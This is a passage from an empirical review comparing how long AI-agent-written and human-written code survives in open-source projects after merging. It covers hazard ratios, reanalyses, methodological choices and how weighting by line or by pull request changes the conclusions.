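Timing may explain more of the supervised assistants' advantage. Their median pull request merged on 18 June 2025, compared with 9 April for both Devin and people, so the months after merging fell in different parts of the year. When Rahman and colleagues compared only code from the same project and month, the supervised assistants' hazard ratio was 0.96, with an interval from 0.74 to 1.24. This estimate is imprecise because few projects had both kinds of code in the same month, but timing could still account for the advantage. Among pull requests merged from 16 May onwards, Devin's code also lasted longer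 than human code (hazard ratio 0.61), although only 133 of its pull requests remained.

The result for supervised assistants mainly reflects Copilot (0.75) and Codex (0.69), which wrote 980 of the group's 1,055 pull requests. The estimates for Cursor (1.81) and Claude Code (1.66) are in the opposite direction, but they are based on 44 and 31 pull requests and could easily be due to chance. The study therefore provides very little evidence about Claude Code, which now opens more public pull requests than any other agent.

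The January 2026 version had nearly the same overall hazard ratio, 0.842, but a weaker design. It covered 210,184 lines in 201 projects and compared agent and human code across all of them, adjusting for project features such as stars and the number of contributors. It identified each line by its number in the file, which can shift when someone adds code above it. It reported that 53.9% of agent lines and 69.3% of human lines had changed, about twice the shares in the current version. The interval around the hazard ratio was 0.833 to 0.852, which is far too narrow if lines from one project tend to change together.

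In January, Rahman and colleagues concluded that agent code survives significantly longer than human code. They now conclude only that it doesn't change sooner, and that the evidence for longer survival depends on the weighting.

### How much of the changed code do people remove?

Both versions count any change to a line, including a new variable name or an extra space. Deletion is only one kind of change, so a hazard ratio of 0.83 doesn't mean projects remove agent code 17% more slowly.

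In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, published in November 2026, Rahman and colleagues followed almost the same lines with a more accurate method and sorted the first change to each one by type. Their figures make it possible to estimate how many lines disappeared:

| | Supervised assistants | Devin | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed or deleted by the end of 2025 | 20.1% | 21.5% | 25.0% |
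| Of those, deleted individually | 20.8% | 10.3% | 12.9% |
| Of those, deleted with the whole file | 15.5% | 29.2% | 27.8% |
| Deleted, as a share of all lines (calculated) | 7.3% | 8.5% | 10.2% |

The last row is the closest measure to a post-merge deletion rate, and it doesn't suggest that projects delete more agent code than human code. The figure is rough because it misses lines that were edited before they were deleted, it doesn't compare code within projects, and a few very large pull requests strongly influence it. Whole-file deletions account for more than two thirds of the human lines deleted after merge and nearly three quarters of Devin's, compared with about two fifths of the methods deleted before merge.

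### Studies that reach different conclusions

Popescu and colleagues, whose work Rahman and colleagues summarise, found that human code survives longer than agent code. They checked whether all the lines added in the first commit of each pull request were still unchanged after three days, one week and three weeks. This was true of human commits more often than of commits from any of five agents, though the differences were small.

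One possible reason is commit size. Agents often put a whole pull request into one commit, while people more often spread the work over several, so an agent's first commit may have more lines that could change. If each line independently had a 1% chance of changing, a 10-line commit would survive intact 90% of the time and a 100-line commit only 37% of the time. The longest window was also only three weeks, and the advantage for agent code in *Will It Survive?* appeared later than that.

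Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, found no clear difference in how soon agent and human lines were changed. They followed lines in 182 projects from May 2025 to May 2026, so their data include newer agents than AIDev's. At the end, 75.8% of agent lines and 65.6% of human lines were unchanged, but the agent lines were newer on average, so they had had less time to change. After survival analysis accounted for this, the hazard ratio was 1.11, with an interval from 0.85 to 1.45.

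However, the reasons for the changes differed. Agent lines underwent corrective changes, mostly bug fixes, at a rate 49% higher than human lines (interval 5% to 112%). The absolute gap was only 1.3 percentage points, with bug fixes changing 4.0% of agent lines and 2.7% of human lines within 180 days.

The results also varied greatly between projects. For each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of pull requests a project merged without review, the hazard ratio for removal of its agent code relative to its human code was about 6% higher. Xia and Miller present this as an association, since projects that skip reviews may differ in other ways.

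*Who Finishes the Job?* examines whether merged pull requests needed a fix within 30 days. The researchers first looked for later pull requests in the same project that AIDev had labelled as fixes and that changed at least one of the same files. They found candidates for 20.9% of agent pull requests and 14.7% of human ones. They then used a language model, Claude Opus 4.8, to check whether the later pull request in each pair repaired the earlier one. A person reviewed a sample of the confirmed fixes and found that 90% were correct.

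Confirmed fixes followed 74 of 2,012 agent pull requests (3.68%) and 95 of 4,063 human ones (2.34%). Within the same projects, the odds of a confirmed fix were 1.62 times as high for agent pull requests (interval 1.10 to 2.39). About half of the fixes came within a week.

People made 89.1% of the fixes to human code, and the agent that wrote the code made 69.6% of the fixes to agent code. The second figure is probably too high, because the researchers took both the original pull requests and the possible fixes from AIDev and couldn't find fixes by people whose pull requests weren't in the human sample. The same limit may have inflated the 1.62 figure, because fixes to agent code come more often from agents, whose pull requests are easier to find in the dataset.

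Kraishan (2026) used the same dataset in *Not All Agents Are Equal* and got a more favourable result for agents. Projects reverted Codex's pull requests about half as often as human ones. Kraishan also measured churn by counting later commits to each pull request's most-changed file over 90 days. Rahman and colleagues report that, by this measure, no agent's code changed more than human code.

### Nine choices that affect the answer

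These studies use different data, but they also define and count changes differently. In their November reanalysis, Rahman and colleagues identified nine choices that any such study has to make, and tested how much each one matters:

| Choice | Effect in the reanalysis |
|---|---|
| How to follow a line | Using line numbers roughly doubles the recorded changes |
| Which files to include | 46.5% of human lines change if copied and machine-generated files are included, 25.0% if not |
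| What to count | Devin's hazard ratio is 0.90 by line, 1.19 by pull request and 1.56 by block of lines |
| What counts as a change | 18.8% of edits to a line's content alter only the spacing |
| How to identify the reason for a change | Keyword rules find that Devin's code changes for different reasons than human code, but language models don't |
| Whether to compare code across projects or within them | Devin's hazard ratio is 0.90 across projects and 1.06 within them |
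| How to calculate uncertainty | 15 of Devin's 22 results across projects show earlier changes, or only 3 |
| How long to follow the code | Requiring eight months moves Devin's hazard ratio from 0.90 to 1.70 |
| How to identify who made a change | People make 87.7% of the changes to agent code, or 83.7% if commits naming an agent as co-author count as the agent's |

One of the researchers checked 299 lines by hand and found that 35.9% of the changes recorded by line number were real, compared with 98.7% when the method followed the line itself. The January version identified lines by number, which probably explains why its shares of changed lines were so high.

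Including copied and machine-generated files is also misleading. Almost all of those lines were in human pull requests, mostly in one bundled file that a tool rewrites as a whole. Without these files, both groups of agents had hazard ratios of about 0.9. Including them lowered the ratios to just under 0.4, which made agent code seem to last far longer than human code.

Rahman and colleagues ran 88 versions of the analysis (a specification curve) to see how the choices work together. Half of the versions were for Devin and half for the supervised assistants, and each half had 22 comparisons across projects and 22 within them. They calculated the uncertainty in more than one way, including treating every line as independent and grouping (clustering) lines by project.

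| Comparison with human code | Lines independent: lasts longer / no difference / changes sooner | Clustered by project: lasts longer / no difference / changes sooner |
|---|---|---|
| Devin, across projects | 5 / 2 / 15 | 1 / 18 / 3 |
| Devin, within projects | 11 / 4 / 7 | 0 / 22 / 0 |
| Supervised assistants, across projects | 21 / 0 / 1 | 13 / 9 / 0 |
| Supervised assistants, within projects | 21 / 0 / 1 | 11 / 10 / 1 |

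Treating lines as independent can produce a statistically significant result in either direction for Devin. Most of these results are no longer significant after clustering by project.

With 88 analyses, some will look significant by chance. To find out how many, the researchers repeated the analyses after shuffling the labels on the pull requests 500 times, which made any link between author and outcome random. Three results in which Devin's code changed sooner remained, but the shuffled data often produced that many. The 13 and 11 results in which the supervised assistants' code lasted longer were more than chance would normally produce.

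Only 31 projects had both Devin's code and human code, so the comparison within projects could reliably detect only a difference of at least roughly threefold. The lack of a difference there doesn't show that Devin's code lasts as long as human code.

### One large pull request can reverse the result

The choice of what to count is harder to settle, because weighting by line and weighting by pull request are both reasonable. In an invented example, an agent and a group of developers each merge three pull requests, with 1,000 lines in total per side:

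| Agent's pull requests | Lines | Lines later changed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| New file format | 900 | 45 | 5% |
| Time zone fix | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| Unit conversion fix | 50 | 20 | 40% |

Suppose that later commits change 20% of the lines in each of the developers' pull requests. If those commits change 85 of the agent's 1,000 lines, the agent's rate by line is 8.5%, and its code looks much more stable than the developers' code. But the agent's average by pull request is (5% + 40% + 40%) / 3, or 28.3%, which makes its code look less stable.

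A single pull request also had a large effect on Devin's result. It added 36,537 lines to the pdfme project, which was 41.7% of Devin's lines in the reanalysis, and later commits changed only 4.8% of the lines it added. With every line counted equally, Devin's hazard ratio across all projects was 0.90, but without that pull request it was 1.42. Neither figure differs significantly from 1 with clustering by project, though someone analyzing the data less carefully could have reported either as a clear finding.

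The same pull request also accounts for most of the effect of following code for longer. It merged too late to have eight months of data, so a study that requires eight months of data would exclude it.

Weighting by line measures how much of the agent's code in the codebase is still unchanged. Weighting by pull request is more useful to a maintainer who wants to know what usually happens after merging an agent's work. Reporting both, along with the share of lines in the largest pull requests, shows when one contribution determines the result.

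### Repeating the other studies on the same data

Rahman and colleagues also applied the other researchers' designs to their own lines, as closely as the data allowed:

| Study | Original result | Result on the same set of lines |
|---|---|---|
| Popescu and colleagues | Human commits keep all their lines more often than any agent's | After three weeks, 91.7% of human lines are unchanged, more than for Devin (88.6%) and Claude Code (81.8%) but less than for Copilot (96.1%) and Codex (93.2%) |
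| Xia and Miller | Hazard ratio of 1.49 for corrective changes | 0.68 with keyword rules, 1.37 with language models, neither significant |
| Kraishan | Copilot's code churns less than human code | Same direction, but no agent differs significantly once the analysis accounts for the project |
| *Who Finishes the Job?* | Odds of a confirmed fix 1.62 times as high | Odds of any change 0.86 times as high, not significant |

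The last row doesn't contradict the original, since agent code could need more fixes while changing less often overall. Xia and Miller's corrective result isn't refuted either. Their classifier agreed with a person's labels far better (Cohen's kappa of 0.94 on 100 commits) than the keyword rules in the reanalysis did (0.38 on 618), and the language models' estimate of 1.37 is fairly close to 1.49.

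However, after Rahman and colleagues corrected for known errors in the language models' labels, bug fixes made up about 24% of the commits that changed code, whether the code came from supervised assistants, Devin or people. Two studies found more bug fixes for agent code, so a modest increase seems plausible, but it isn't established.

### Findings that hold up

The supervised assistants' code probably doesn't change sooner than human code. Of the 44 hazard ratios for this group, 42 were below 1. Copilot accounts for much of this result. It was the only agent in the reanalysis whose code lasted significantly longer than human code in the same projects (hazard ratio 0.65, interval 0.46 to 0.95).

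People do most of the later work on agent code. They made 87.7% of the commits that first changed an agent's lines, and the agents' share never exceeded about 30% in Rahman and colleagues' main comparisons, whatever the unit or period. When an agent made the change, it was nearly always the one that had written the code. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, most confirmed fixes also came from the same agent. This is consistent with people making most later changes, because fixes are only a small part of those changes.

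Devin changed its own code again after a median of 2.8 days, compared with 42 days for Copilot. In a sample of 20 of these follow-up commits by Devin, 14 continued the original task or a series of similar tasks. An early change can therefore mean that the agent is still working, rather than that someone found a fault in the code.

Individual projects can differ greatly from the average over all 215, so a team can't safely assume that the average applies to its own code. In the project weave, later commits changed 17.2% of the lines written by supervised assistants and 93.2% of those written by humans. In mini-qr, they changed 73.3% of the assistants' lines and 1.3% of the human lines, though the assistants had written only 30 lines there.

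### Lessons for counting deletions before merge

The 2.6% and 9.9% deletion rates in *What to Cut?* also depend on weighting, since each method counts once. Suppose one revised pull request loses 2 of its 40 methods and another loses 1 of its 2. The deletion rate is 3 out of 42, or 7%, across all methods, but 27.5% when averaged by pull request. Kan Watanabe and colleagues could report both rates from their existing data.

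A comparison of agent and human code needs to use the same projects for both, because some projects ask contributors to remove every unused helper and others merge almost anything that passes their tests. It should also leave out generated files, because removing one can delete hundreds of methods that nobody reviewed individually.

The time a pull request stays open also affects how much of its code is deleted before merge. *Who Finishes the Job?* cites research in which agent pull requests finished within minutes to hours, which leaves little time for a method to be deleted. Survival analysis could account for this by measuring the time from when a pull request opens until a method is deleted or the pull request merges. That would show whether people delete agent methods at a lower rate per day of review or just spend less time reviewing them.
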